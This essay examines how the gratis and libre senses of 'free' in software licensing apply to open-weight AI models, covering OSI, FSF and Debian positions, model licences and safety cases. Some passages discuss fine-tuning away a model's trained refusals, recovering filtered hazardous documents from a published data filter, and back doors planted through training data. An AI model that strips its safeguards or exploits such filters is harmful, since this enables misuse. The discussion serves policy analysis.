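# Gratis versus libre: does the meaning of "free" in open-source licensing change the safety case for releasing model weights?

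## Free of charge and free to modify

In software licensing, the English word "free" has two meanings, which some writers distinguish with borrowed words. A program is *gratis* if people can get it at no charge, and *libre* if its users may run, study, change and share it, whatever its price. Whether a program is libre depends on its licence, the document in which a copyright holder sets out what other people may do with a work.

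The distinction between software that is free of charge and software that is free to modify is about forty years old and began with text editors and operating systems. It matters for AI because many developers now publish trained models that anyone can download for nothing, under licences that forbid some uses. People call such models "free" or "open source", terms that had fairly exact meanings before anyone applied them to AI.

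### Liberty, not price

The libre sense of the word owes most to Richard Stallman, a programmer who joined MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab in 1971. His essay *The GNU Project* describes the lab as a place where programmers routinely shared their work and anyone could ask to read the source code, the text that programmers write and edit. By the early 1980s that community had collapsed. Users of the new machines had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to get even an executable copy of the operating system (the form a computer runs). Someone also refused to give the lab the source code for the program that controlled its printer, which lacked features the staff badly wanted. In January 1984 Stallman quit his job and began writing GNU, a replacement for the Unix operating system that people would be free to share and change.

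His early wording invited a misunderstanding he has been correcting ever since. In *The GNU Manifesto*, Stallman (1985) promised to "give it away free" and looked forward to system software as free as air. He called this wording careless in a later footnote. He had meant that nobody would have to pay for *permission* to use GNU, but people thought he meant that copies should always cost little or nothing. The footnote separates two payments that a shop normally combines, one for the copy and one for permission to use it. A libre licence allows the first charge but not the second.

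The earliest known definition came a year later in *GNU's Bulletin* (1986), the newsletter of the Free Software Foundation, the charity Stallman had set up to support the work. It had two parts: users should have the freedom to copy a program and redistribute it to their neighbours, and the freedom to change it, "so that you can control it instead of it controlling you". Changing a program required access to its source code. *GNU's Bulletin* (1996) still listed "two specific freedoms", which users had whether or not they had paid.

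The present definition, in the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, has four:

- Freedom 0: to run the program as you wish, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how the program works and change it, which requires the source code.
- Freedom 2: to redistribute copies.
- Freedom 3: to distribute copies of your changed versions, which again requires the source code.

The odd numbering is an accident of history. According to a footnote by the GNU Project, there were three freedoms "around 1990", numbered from 1. Its members then realised that the freedom to run a program needed explicit mention, judged it more basic than the others, and put it in front without renumbering. (The date is hard to square with the January 1996 newsletter and its two freedoms, so the numbered list is probably some years younger than the footnote makes it.)

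The footnote does not explain why the gap mattered, but the older text makes the reason clear. The 1986 definition addressed the restrictions programmers faced at the time, which were secret source code and bans on copying. A licence that provided the source and let everyone copy and change the program, but forbade armies to run it, would have met that definition as worded, but it would violate freedom 0.

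The freedom covers any kind of person or organisation and any kind of job, and users do not have to tell the developer what they are doing. The licence must allow commercial use. The GNU Project also requires the freedoms to be irrevocable for anyone who keeps to the licence, so a developer who regrets a release cannot later withdraw the permission or add conditions to it.

Stallman argues in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* that freedom 0 does not exempt people who run a program for a terrible purpose from the law. Fraud remains a crime whatever the licence permits, so a clause against it would be superfluous. A clause against torture would fail because licences need courts to enforce them, and a state that tortures will ignore the licence and find grounds to dismiss the suit. Stallman doubts that copyright law lets developers control lawful activities that some people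 abhor, such as experiments on animals, and he thinks the result would be bad if it did. An operating system has hundreds of components. If every author banned whatever they disliked, users would have to read hundreds of licences before starting any task, and most would give up and switch to proprietary systems, whose owners deny users the four freedoms.

Stallman also makes a moral argument, which does not depend on whether the clauses work. He argues that someone who sells pens should have no power over what buyers write, even though some will write orders to torture a dissident, and that the same applies to the maker of a text editor or a compiler.

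The practical argument seems to cover crimes that states already punish and crimes that states commit. It applies much less well to a company that would respect a licence clause because its lawyers read licences, or to harmful conduct too new for any statute to cover. The pen comparison is also limited, because a pen adds very little to what a torturer can do. Someone who thinks a particular program adds a great deal need not accept the comparison.

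### Libre at a price, gratis with strings

Stallman sold free software from the start. In 1985 he put his text editor, GNU Emacs, on a server at MIT, where anyone with a network connection could copy it for nothing. Many people who wanted it had no connection, and Stallman had no job, so he offered to mail it on tape for $150. The Free Software Foundation later took over the business and wrote in its 1986 newsletter that Emacs was free, but "our distribution service is not". Sales of copies and related services used to bring in most of the foundation's income.

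The GNU Project's *Selling Free Software* goes further and urges distributors to charge as much as they wish or can. A licence that forbids people to sell copies is nonfree. The GNU General Public License (GPL), which Stallman wrote for GNU, sets no limit on the price of a copy, with one exception. A distributor who ships only the executable must supply the source code on request and cannot charge a prohibitive fee for it, such as a billion dollars, because that would withhold the source while pretending to offer it.

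A proprietary program that costs nothing is gratis but not libre, because its users still may not change or share it. Lowering a program's price does not give users those permissions.

| | Libre | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| **Gratis** | GNU Emacs, copied from the MIT server in 1985 | A proprietary program that a shop gives away |
| **Paid** | GNU Emacs, on a tape from Stallman for $150 | Unix in the 1980s, under a paid licence and a nondisclosure agreement |

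Emacs appears twice because it was the same program with the same freedoms, and only the route to the customer differed.

Price and freedom are separate in principle, but in practice the freedom to redistribute software tends to lower its price. The GNU Project's *Free Software Foundation* explains that GPL software tends to be cheap because everyone who has a copy may resell it or give it away, so buyers can look for a lower price. The first customer to pay $150 for the tape could lawfully have given copies to a whole department. Charging for a libre release therefore does little to limit who ends up with it, while charging for a restricted program can do more because the licence forbids the buyer to undercut the seller.

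Users can also receive a libre program without its freedoms. MIT released the X Window System, the graphical layer for Unix, under a permissive licence, which is a standard licence that sets few conditions and does not limit what the software is used for. Computer companies adapted X and shipped it only as executables, under the same nondisclosure agreements as the rest of their systems. Stallman observes that whether X was free software then depended on where one looked, because MIT's release was free but most users ran a proprietary version. He designed the GPL to prevent this by letting people change and redistribute a program but not add their own restrictions, an arrangement he calls copyleft. Permissive and copyleft licences both count as libre.

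### The Open Source Definition

In January 1998 Netscape announced that it would publish the source code of its web browser. A group of programmers saw a chance to win over business, but thought the name "free software" was an obstacle. Eric Raymond, in *Helping Netscape Make History*, gave two reasons that year: the word "free" was ambiguous, and the term "makes a lot of corporate types nervous". The group settled on "open source", a term that Christine Peterson had suggested. In *How I coined the term 'open source'*, however, she recalls that nobody raised political issues and that the problem was only that the old name confused newcomers. Both accounts may be accurate about different people in the room. The Open Source Initiative (2006), which Raymond and Bruce Perens founded that February, says the new label was meant to distinguish a "pragmatic, business-case" approach from the philosophical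 and political one.

The new body needed a test for licences. Perens had already drafted one for Debian, a volunteer project that assembles a libre operating system, and Debian's developers had adopted it in 1997. Without its references to Debian, it became the Open Source Definition, which has hardly changed since, apart from a tenth clause added in 2004.

Much of the Open Source Definition covers the same ground as the four freedoms. The licence must let people redistribute the program without a royalty and must allow modified versions, and the program must come with source code in the form a programmer would prefer to edit. Two further clauses matter most for AI models, and the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) explains the reasoning behind them.

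Clause 5 bars discrimination against any person or group, with the stated aim of letting the widest range of people contribute. The clause applies even where the law itself discriminates. A licence may remind users of export controls, but may not make compliance with them a condition of the licence.

Clause 6 of the Open Source Definition bars licences from restricting use in any "field of endeavor", and gives business and genetic research as examples. The annotation explains the clause as a defence against licences that shut out commercial users, and does not discuss weapons or surveillance. But the clause has no exception for dangerous fields, so a licence that bans only weapons design fails it, as does one that bans commercial use.

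The tenth clause matters less, but it also affects downloads. A licence may not depend on the user clicking "I agree", because people also distribute copies in ways that don't provide a button to click.

Stallman (1998) answered the new movement within two weeks in *It's Still Free Software*, conceding that "free software" is ambiguous but arguing that "open source" is worse. His reason was that "free software" has two natural meanings, one of them correct, while the only natural meaning of "open source", that people can get the source code, is wrong. He pointed to Qt, a programming library whose source anyone could get but which was not free software. People now often make the mistake he described when they call an AI model open source because they can download it.

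Stallman's deeper objection was to the open-source campaign's motive. Raymond's announcement of November 1998, now on the Open Source Initiative's *OSI Launch* (2007) page, described the campaign as a case for free software on grounds of "reliability, cost, and strategic business risk". Stallman argues in *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software* that a nonfree program is a social wrong however well it works. He writes that an open-source enthusiast who is shown an excellent proprietary program will ask for a copy, while a free software activist will turn it down and support a project to replace it.

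The two camps nonetheless accept nearly the same programs. Stallman finds the open-source criteria a little looser and names only a few exceptions, including Open Watcom, whose licence does not let people modify the program and use the result privately. Both camps reject restrictions on what a program may be used for, but they would have to defend that position differently. If someone showed that a ban on a few dangerous uses left a program just as reliable and widely adopted, the open-source argument from practical benefit would be much weaker against that ban. Stallman would also lose part of his practical case, since he predicts that such bans would drive users to proprietary systems, but he would keep his moral argument that developers should not have that power over what users do.

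### Models, weights and safety cases

The kind of AI model behind a chatbot consists mostly of numbers called *weights*, often many billions of them. Training starts with nearly random weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the model's output fits a huge body of examples. Running the model also requires a comparatively short program. Nobody writes the weights by hand or can read them as a programmer reads source code, so people disagree about what counts as a model's "source code".

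A developer can keep a model's weights on its own computers and let customers send in requests. It can then see the requests, refuse some of them, close accounts, and quickly replace the model. If it publishes the weights instead, the model becomes an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone can download, under whatever licence. The developer cannot see what happens on other people's machines and cannot recall the copies. Anyone who obtains, changes, runs or builds on the released model is a *downstream actor*. Some downstream actors are *hosts*, companies that run a model on their own machines and sell access to customers, who then don't need powerful hardware.

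*Fine-tuning* is further training that changes how a finished model behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes so that it handles medical abbreviations. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training because the model already has its general abilities.

Developers also add *safeguards*, measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. They train the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions for making a nerve agent, and this training is stored in the weights. They also run safeguards outside the model on their own servers, such as a filter that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. A person who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but has no filters unless they install some.

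Free-software theory has a clear position on trained refusals. According to the GNU Project, a program whose code arbitrarily rejects some inputs does not violate freedom 0, because nobody is forbidding the user to run it. Freedoms 1 and 3 let users remove the obstruction and share the result. Stallman also gives developers full control over which functions they build in. On this reasoning, a developer may publish a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents and still call it libre, but only if the licence lets people remove the refusal, which is the change a safety team would most like to prevent.

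Many developers are unwilling to go that far and add restrictions to their licences. A *behavioural restriction* forbids named purposes, such as weapons or surveillance. A *commercial restriction* limits business use, often above a threshold of revenue or users. A licence with either restriction meets neither definition, even if the download costs nothing. In the table above, such a model belongs beside the program that the shop gives away.

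A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk of doing something is acceptable. To justify releasing a model, a developer might argue that tests show it gives a novice little useful help in making a biological weapon, that it refuses where it could help, that the refusals hold up against people who try to get round them, and that any remaining help adds little because the same information is already available elsewhere. The last step concerns *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. Each step needs its own evidence, and if one fails, whether the conclusion still holds depends on the strength of the others. The developer might also add that the licence forbids weapons work, but how much this strengthens the case depends on whom the licence would stop.

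### Permission, ability and cost

Arguments about "free" models tend to conflate what a downstream actor is allowed to do with a model, what that actor is able to do, and what it costs.

A licence can permit a use that the law prohibits. A libre licence, for example, allows people to use a program for any purpose, but using it to commit fraud is still a crime.

An actor's ability to modify software depends on what they have and know how to use, and it can fall short of what the licence permits. Stallman describes devices that contain software under a libre licence but run only versions with an approved signature. The first he noticed was the TiVo video recorder. The owner has the right to change the program but cannot usefully run the changed version on the device. Ability can also exceed permission. If a licence for model weights forbids fine-tuning for some purpose, a person with the file,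 suitable hardware and the skill can do it anyway.

Using software can cost much more than the price of the copy. In 1986 anyone could have Emacs for nothing, but it took up about 525 kilobytes before the user opened any files, and the Free Software Foundation warned that it probably would not run on an IBM PC clone for lack of memory. A gratis program was of little use to someone who could not afford the machine. The same problem is greater with large open-weight models, and hosting companies make money by running them for users. Users can also pay for skills they lack. Stallman argued in 1985 that users with the source code did not need to be programmers, since they could hire one.

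Suppose a hospital and a ring of fraudsters download the same weights, gratis, under a licence that permits the hospital's work but forbids fraud. Their files are identical, so if they have similar hardware and similarly skilled staff, they can make the same changes at about the same expense.

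## What software freedom requires when the program is a trained model

A permissive licence on a model's weights lets anyone run the model for any purpose, change it and pass it on. Those permissions alone would not make an ordinary program free software, because freedoms 1 and 3 also require access to the source code. If a company releases an executable under the MIT licence but withholds the source, people have permission to change the program but little practical ability to do so. People who agree about nearly everything else in free software disagree about which part of a model counts as its source code, and therefore about whether a developer who publishes the weights but not the training data has withheld the source.

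### Source code or object code

A compiler turns source code into object code, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Weights look a lot like object code, since a machine produces them from something else. But people often modify models by fine-tuning the weights, while hardly anyone modifies a program by editing its object code.

The usual test for source code, found in both the Open Source Definition and the GPL, is whether it is the form a programmer would prefer to edit. For a model, the preferred form seems to depend on what someone wants to change. A hospital adapting a model to its clinical notes would start from the weights even if it had all the training data, because that is far cheaper than training from scratch. Someone who learns that the data included a fraudulent drug trial, and wants a model trained without it, needs the data.

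In August 2023 a correspondent on a GNU mailing list asked whether models are "just data" or more like object code. Stallman replied that he had tentatively concluded the question is not crucial. He said models are certainly part of the control over how a system behaves, so developers ought to release them under a free licence. In the examples he had heard of, no developer had done so, and companies either kept their models on servers or published them under licences that restrict freedom 0. He did not mention training data, so weights released under Apache 2.0 would seem to meet what he asked for then.

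*The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024) reports that in October 2024 the Free Software Foundation called machine learning applications "only partially software". The foundation said its eventual criteria would require the raw training data and associated scripts, as well as the software, to carry the four freedoms.

In *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, a February 2025 talk, the foundation's executive director and licensing manager, Kooyman and Siewicz, said that the parts of an application that are not software have no equivalent of source code. The foundation does not claim that training data is source code. Kooyman and Siewicz concluded that, to control their computing, users must be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as train it further. They called the criteria a work in progress with no deadline. In April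 2026 the foundation repeated much the same criteria while attacking licences that ban harmful uses. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* lists them as complete training inputs, training settings, the trained model and the source code.

FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* quotes the foundation as accepting that developers of some nonfree applications may have "valid moral reasons" for withholding training data, such as personal medical records. Such an application would still be nonfree, but using it "could be ethically excusable" if it helped with a specialised job vital to society, such as diagnosing disease. Its software would have to be free, and users would have to be able to train it further, retrain it, or both.

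That differs greatly from Stallman's blanket condemnation of nonfree programs. The foundation's example is about protecting people whose records are in the data. A developer could argue that it has an equally good moral reason to withhold a dataset full of nerve agent chemistry. Even if the foundation agreed, it would presumably still call the model nonfree.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under this definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. To make that possible, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". The description must cover where the data came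 from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and it must list any data that others can download or buy.

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts data into four classes. The developer must share data that anyone may copy and pass on. It must say where to find data that is public but that others may not be free to reshare, and where to get data that is for sale. Only data that the developer cannot share, such as patients' records, may stay private, and then the developer must describe it closely enough for another hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. (The definition itself is a little looser than these answers, because it asks only for a list of the public data and where to obtain it.)

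The initiative argues that training data is not source code because nobody programs a model. People write the Linux kernel and can reliably rebuild it from its source. A model instead acquires its abilities in training, often unpredictably, and even its creators struggle to repeat that training. The initiative adds that practitioners don't necessarily use the original data when they modify a trained model. Its volunteer groups judged the code for training and data processing more important for making such changes.

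The initiative's other argument is legal. Laws that let a hospital train a model on medical records often forbid it to publish them, and copyright and the protection of Indigenous knowledge create similar problems. The initiative says that if the definition required all the data, open source AI would shrink to a tiny niche.

Unpredictability seems to me a weak reason for doing without the data. If nobody can explain a model's behaviour by reading its weights, people who want to study it need other evidence even more. The legal argument is better, but it concerns the consequences of a strict definition, not what the source of a model is. The foundation accepts the same facts about medical records and concludes that such a model is nonfree. Cassel lists several developers already working in the niche by late 2024, including the French company Pleias, which had released a dataset of over two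 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) under permissive terms.

Bruce Perens thinks AI never needed a definition beyond the one he drafted for software. His alternative, as FOSS Force quotes it, is to require both the software that runs the AI and its training data to meet the original definition, because the data is the model's source code. Perens told Cassel that a special definition for AI invites others, perhaps a "Commercial Open Source Definition" that omits rights considered troublesome, and perhaps eventually one for each company. The Software Freedom Conservancy has a separate worry in *Open Source AI Definition OSAID Erodes FOSS*, that defining open source AI so early biased the definition towards what the first companies were already doing.

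A year later Perens had not changed his mind, but he noted a difficult case in FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025). If an AI system remembers conversations, he said, its user becomes an open source contributor, and many people would rather keep their conversations private. This is a drawback of treating data as source, since Perens's rule would then require the system's operator to publish what users had told it.

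The foundation and the initiative are closer on theory than their supporters suggest. In *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a thread on the initiative's forum, a reply defending the initiative said that both bodies deny that training data is source code in the usual sense. The reply also suggested that the foundation had not clearly required the data to be free, but by then or soon afterwards the foundation's director, Zoë Kooyman, told Cassel that no application is free unless all its training data respects the four freedoms. The two organisations can therefore agree about what source code is and still disagree about what a developer must publish.

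### Debian's unfinished debate

Debian, the volunteer project whose guidelines became the Open Source Definition, needs a practical answer because its developers have to decide which files to ship. Files that meet the guidelines can go into "main", the archive section that makes up the official system. In April 2025 the developer Mo Zhou proposed keeping a model out of main if it came without its original training data or training program, even under an acceptable licence. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) lists eight developers who seconded the proposal. The proposal describes releasing a useful model under MIT or Apache 2.0 as "a generous act", but according to an appendix, almost no useful existing model could enter main under the rule.

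In *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, Russ Allbery (2025) argued for requiring a model's training data. Others in the debate had pointed out that people adapt models by training the finished weights further. Allbery compared this to using a software library without modifying it. Programmers rarely need to change libc, the basic library that most programs on the system call, but Debian would never ship it without source, because occasionally someone does. Allbery also distrusted the conclusion that training data isn't source, because treating it as source is so impractical that people are tempted to look for reasons why it isn't.

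Sam Hartman disagreed from experience. Hartman (2025) argued in *Proposal Alternative* that training costs so much that the model itself is often the preferred form for modification, and that developers who had the original data would not choose to start from it. He compared fine-tuning to work in Smalltalk, a programming environment whose users alter a live system and save its whole state. But he added that weights don't count as the preferred form if the developer prefers another form and keeps it private. The result depends on how strictly one applies this condition, since a company may prefer weights for fine-tuning its old models but an improved private dataset for building each new one.

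Thorsten Glaser's *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on (AI) Models* (2025) was stricter than Zhou's text in at least one respect, because it required developers to train only on legally obtained works and honour all of those works' licences.

Debian never voted on these proposals. Zhou (2025) wrote in *withdrawing Proposal A* that the community was "underprepared", and wanted first to find out which existing packages the rule would affect. Hartman (2025) withdrew his proposal on 8 May, noting in *Withdrawing my option* that it lacked enough seconds anyway. Debian's August 2026 vote on AI was about whether developers may use it in their own contributions, and Linuxiac's *Debian Says Yes to Generative AI, but Keeps Humans Accountable* reports that they chose to allow it.

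Debian is unusual in applying its guidelines to everything it ships, according to *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025), a message in the same debate. Many distributions apply such rules only to executable code and accept nonfree data, such as the artwork in a game. If one of them classed weights as data, it could ship them under almost any terms.

The G7 digital ministers adopted names for degrees of openness in May 2026, after three months of work with the Open Source Initiative (G7, 2026). European law has its own test. The table lists the ministers' names alongside the results under the initiative's definition, the foundation's draft criteria and Zhou's proposal.

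| What the developer publishes | G7 name | Open Source AI Definition | Foundation's draft criteria | Zhou's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and the code to run them, with restrictions on use | Weights Available AI | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The same, under an open-source licence | Open Weights AI | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Also the training code, with a description of any data it cannot share | Open Source AI | Passes | Fails | Fails |
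| Also all the training data | Open Source AI with Open Data | Passes | Passes if the data is libre | Passes, at least if the data is libre |

Releasing only the weights under a permissive licence therefore meets none of the three standards. The standards differ only in whether they accept a release that includes everything except data the developer cannot share.

### The four freedoms in practice

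Olmo, a language model from the Seattle research nonprofit Ai2, is a good example of a full release. Ai2 publishes the weights, the code, the full training data and *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved partway through training. Olmo, EleutherAI's Pythia and Google's T5 were among the models that passed when the Open Source Initiative's volunteers tested its definition of open source AI. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing components, incompatible terms, or both.

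Freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose, is the same whether or not the training data is released with the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run permissively licensed weights for any purpose, and the training data does not help them do so.

Freedom 1 differs most. With weights alone, a user can test the model, examine its internal calculations and fine-tune it. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (September 2026) says this gives users some of the freedoms "only to a certain degree", because they cannot fully inspect the model to find out why it produced an answer. Olmo's users can search its training text, see how Ai2 processed that text and compare the model at different stages. They may also remove some of the data and train again, but few can pay for that. In his talk *Why you cannot apt install an LLM yet* (2025), Pappacoda,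 one of the Debian developers who seconded Zhou, concedes that large language models are too big for Debian to retrain.

Freedom 2 is simple for weights, which anyone may copy. It is harder for a full release, because much of the training data usually belongs to other people. Allbery gives the example of a program trained to recognise cats in photographs. He thinks the training is probably lawful without the photographers' permission, but he would not call the program free software, since nobody could redistribute the labelled photographs under free terms. In a comment on *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, geofft (2025), a reader of the news site LWN, found the same gap in Zhou's proposal. It excluded models trained on private or inaccessible data, but a great deal of text is public without being free to share, so a training set can be gratis without being libre.

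Freedom 3 lets people publish their fine-tuned versions in either case. Those with the full materials can also publish a corrected dataset or a changed training script, which others can use to build a different model.

People need only the weights to remove a model's trained refusals, so publishing the training data as well adds little to that danger. The training data mostly helps people who want to know what went into the model or to rebuild it.

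### What outsiders can learn from the data

The initiative's September statement gives one example of research that needed an open model. Researchers put new information into Olmo's training data and watched how the model memorised or forgot it. With weights alone, they could have fine-tuned a model on new facts and tested its recall, but they could not have searched its original data to check that the facts were new, or repeated the test at earlier stages of its training. Such findings could help developers judge whether deleting a few dangerous documents would make any difference.

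This study used the full dataset and the checkpoints, so it is better evidence for Olmo's degree of openness than for the initiative's minimum. The initiative's definition lets developers describe some data instead of sharing it, and mentions checkpoints only as something a release "might include".

Pappacoda's slides also quote Arian Ott on an AI model that identified a previously unknown biomarker for cancer. Ott says researchers could make and verify the discovery only because they had the dataset. The slide does not name the model or the study, so I would not put much weight on the example. But the claim is plausible, because without the data it is hard to tell a real biological signal from a quirk in how one hospital collected its samples.

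The main safety argument for open data concerns *back doors*, hidden behaviours that appear only when a model receives a particular kind of input. Allbery notes that researchers have already shown how to implant one by controlling a small part of the training data. He expects companies to have a financial motive for milder tampering, such as making a model describe their products favourably. People who have the data can at least look for the tampering and perhaps rebuild a smaller model without it, while people who have only the weights must reverse engineer them, which is much harder. Zhou planned to implant a back door in a small network on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer, and then ask those who consider weights the preferred form for modification to repair the network by editing the numbers.

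Open data helps much less if the developer is dishonest, because a dishonest developer can publish a clean dataset alongside weights trained on something else. Users of ordinary software can sometimes detect such a mismatch by compiling the source themselves and comparing the result with the program they received. This check is harder for a model because training is, by the initiative's own account, hard to repeat reliably, and for a large model it is also very expensive. Open data therefore protects users most when the developer is honest but someone else has tampered with the pages or files it collected.

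Outsiders can also use the training data to check a developer's safety tests. If a model does badly on questions about pathogens, they can see whether it was trained on much text about them, in which case it might know more than the test revealed. If it does very well on a test of refusals, they can look for the test questions in the data.

Most of these checks require access to the data but not the right to share it. A developer could let the public search its training set, or show it to chosen auditors under a confidentiality agreement, without making anything libre. But rebuilding a model without the suspect data and publishing the result requires both the files and permission to use them.

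### Publishing the filter

Some developers remove hazardous text from the training data so that a model never learns it, and experiments have tested how well this safeguard survives later fine-tuning. To meet the Open Source AI Definition, developers must describe their filtering methods and publish the code they used.

Suppose a developer downloads a large public collection of web pages, runs a program that flags detailed material on making viruses more dangerous, and trains on the rest. The definition does not require the developer to publish the pages it removed, because the requirements cover the data it used. But a downstream actor can download the same collection, run the same filter and keep the pages it rejects, which gives them the documents the developer considered most dangerous, ready for fine-tuning. If the developer publishes the collection both before and after filtering, the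 actor only has to compare the two. The foundation's demand for "raw" training data might, on one reading, require the developer to publish both versions.

How much the published filter helps depends on what the actor could do without it. The pages were already public, and current AI models can sort documents by topic fairly easily. A filter that removes all of virology reveals almost nothing. But if the filter is built on a specialist's list of dangerous techniques, or on examples labelled by experts, a novice could use it to find the few pages out of millions that matter. I expect either kind of filter to save the actor some work, and the second kind to also reduce the expertise they need.

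The training scripts also let someone repeat the whole training run without the filter. Few people could afford this, and anyone who could would probably be able to assemble their own data and write their own scripts. Someone trying to undo the developer's filtering would probably find the list of removed data more useful than the training scripts.

In a foreword to the United Nations University report *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), two Asian Development Bank officials warn that requiring full openness of components such as training data and weights may introduce risks of misuse. The G7 ministers mention "dual-use concerns", meaning that the same technology can serve harmful ends, but their exception for withheld data applies only when sharing is legally or technically impossible.

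A developer who thinks its filtering code is dangerous can show it only to auditors and still publish the weights under Apache 2.0, but the model would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. The definition therefore puts up a small barrier to responsible development, although the Initiative says it neither enforces such development nor puts up barriers to it.

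## What licences on model weights permit and forbid

A developer who publishes a model's weights normally attaches a licence to them. Most of the models below are gratis for most people, but their licences differ widely. Some restrict almost nothing, while others forbid named purposes, limit what businesses may do or exclude whole countries. A single licence can combine several of these restrictions.

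### Permissive licences

DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash, both from leading Chinese developers, still use the standard MIT licence, according to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (roughly, "Open-source models no longer want to let everyone use them for free", 2026). Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss use Apache 2.0.

Under either licence, a company may fine-tune the model, remove its trained refusals, sell access to it and publish the result under its own terms. It must include the copyright notice and the licence text with any copies it distributes. Apache 2.0 also grants an explicit patent licence and adds a few duties, such as marking changed files. Neither licence restricts what the model is used for, so a weapons laboratory has the same permissions as any other user.

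Both licences predate large AI models, and it is unclear how well they fit weights. White (2025), in *The Open Source Legacy and AI’s Licensing Challenge*, points out that a model release mixes code, weights, data and documents. Copyright, database rights and trade secret law may cover different parts, depending on the country. White works at the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, and presents the foundation's solution, the Open Model, Data and Weights License (OpenMDW). It grants permission under all of these laws and patent law for whatever the developer chooses to include. Users must keep the licence text and notices, and they lose their permissions if they start a patent lawsuit over the materials.

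OpenMDW also places no restrictions on the model's outputs. Under the licence for Llama 4, which Meta released in 2025, anyone who uses the model's outputs to improve another model and then distributes that model must put "Llama" at the start of its name.

A developer can release bare weights under OpenMDW, because the licence doesn't require a release to include any particular component. Users would then have permissions at least as broad as MIT's.

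### Bans on named purposes

The idea of a standard licence with behavioural restrictions comes mainly from the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs. In 2022 BigScience, an international research collaboration, and the Responsible AI group published OpenRAIL-M, a reusable licence for models. It lets people use, change and share a model except for purposes listed in an attachment.

The "Open" in OpenRAIL-M has a weaker meaning than in the Open Source Definition. SIL International, an organisation that works on minority languages, adapted the licence for models of Indigenous languages to guard against uses that might harm the communities who speak them. SIL explains that its version is a RAIL-M licence but not an *Open* RAIL-M licence because it restricts commercial use. The bans on harmful purposes did not disqualify it from being called "Open".

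OpenRAIL-M requires anyone who passes the model on to include the licence's bans in their own agreement "as an enforceable provision", since bans that bound only the first person to download the model would achieve little. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, a lawyer's critique of the text, Mitchell finds it unclear who could enforce them. Suppose BigScience releases a model, a second company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass a stranger online. Mitchell cannot tell whether the victim or BigScience could sue, or whether the second company has to. Another clause obliges developers to "require" their users to comply, which might mean adding a sentence to the terms of service or taking violators to court.

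The same question arises for the Gemma models before version 4. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* requires distributors to pass on its use restrictions, in almost the same words as OpenRAIL-M. The terms are clearer about hosts, because they count access over the internet as distribution. A host must therefore bind its customers to the restrictions even though they never receive the weights. The terms also cover *distillation*, in which someone trains another model on Gemma's outputs to make it perform similarly. If a user breaks the terms, Google may end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", though it is hard to see how it could do this on a computer it does not control.

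Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans a long list of uses. Many, such as terrorism, human trafficking and fraud, are crimes almost everywhere, so Stallman's objection that such clauses are superfluous applies to them. But the policy also forbids many lawful uses, including those in the military, the nuclear industry, and the operation of critical infrastructure or heavy machinery. An electricity company that used Llama 4 to help run its grid, or a columnist who passed off the model's writing as human, would probably breach the policy without breaking any law.

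Some of these bans may protect the developer more than the public. A Slashdot commenter recalled that the programming language Java for years had a licence term against safety-critical uses, and suspected that its owner was worried about liability. The clauses on infrastructure and heavy machinery look similar. If a model's mistake caused a city-wide blackout, Meta would want to be able to show that it had told people not to use the model for that purpose.

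For AI safety, the most important item in Meta's policy is a ban on attempts to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Read plainly, this forbids users to fine-tune away the model's refusals, whereas a libre licence must let them make and share that change. But the item comes under a heading about violating the law or other people's rights, so a user could argue that it covers only removals that break the law or violate someone's rights. Which reading is right matters to a researcher who wants to remove the refusals to measure how easily they come off.

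Such a researcher can ask Meta for an exception, since its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites requests from researchers, government agencies and others whose plans the licence or the policy currently prohibits. An army might therefore get permission that a less well-connected applicant would not.

Developers have been much more open about what they forbid than about how they enforce it. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes a 2023 survey of ten leading developers, some of which put their policies in licences and others in terms of service. All ten published lists of permitted and prohibited uses. Three disclosed how they enforced their policies, and two gave users a justification when they took enforcement action.

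### Limits on business use

Llama 4 also carries a commercial restriction, which affects only a handful of very large companies. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), a company needs Meta's express permission if its products and its affiliates' products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release. Meta may refuse for any reason. Because the threshold applies only to that month, a start-up that later grows to a billion users does not need permission.

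The commercial restrictions of 2026 have much lower thresholds, and most of them target hosts. According to Huxiu, this is because running open-weight models for other people has become a large business, and coding tools and agents have greatly increased the amount of text that a model processes for each task. The hosts earn this money from models that someone else paid to train. MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp, which make database, search and cloud computing software, changed their licences from 2018 onwards because cloud companies were making money from their programs in the same way.

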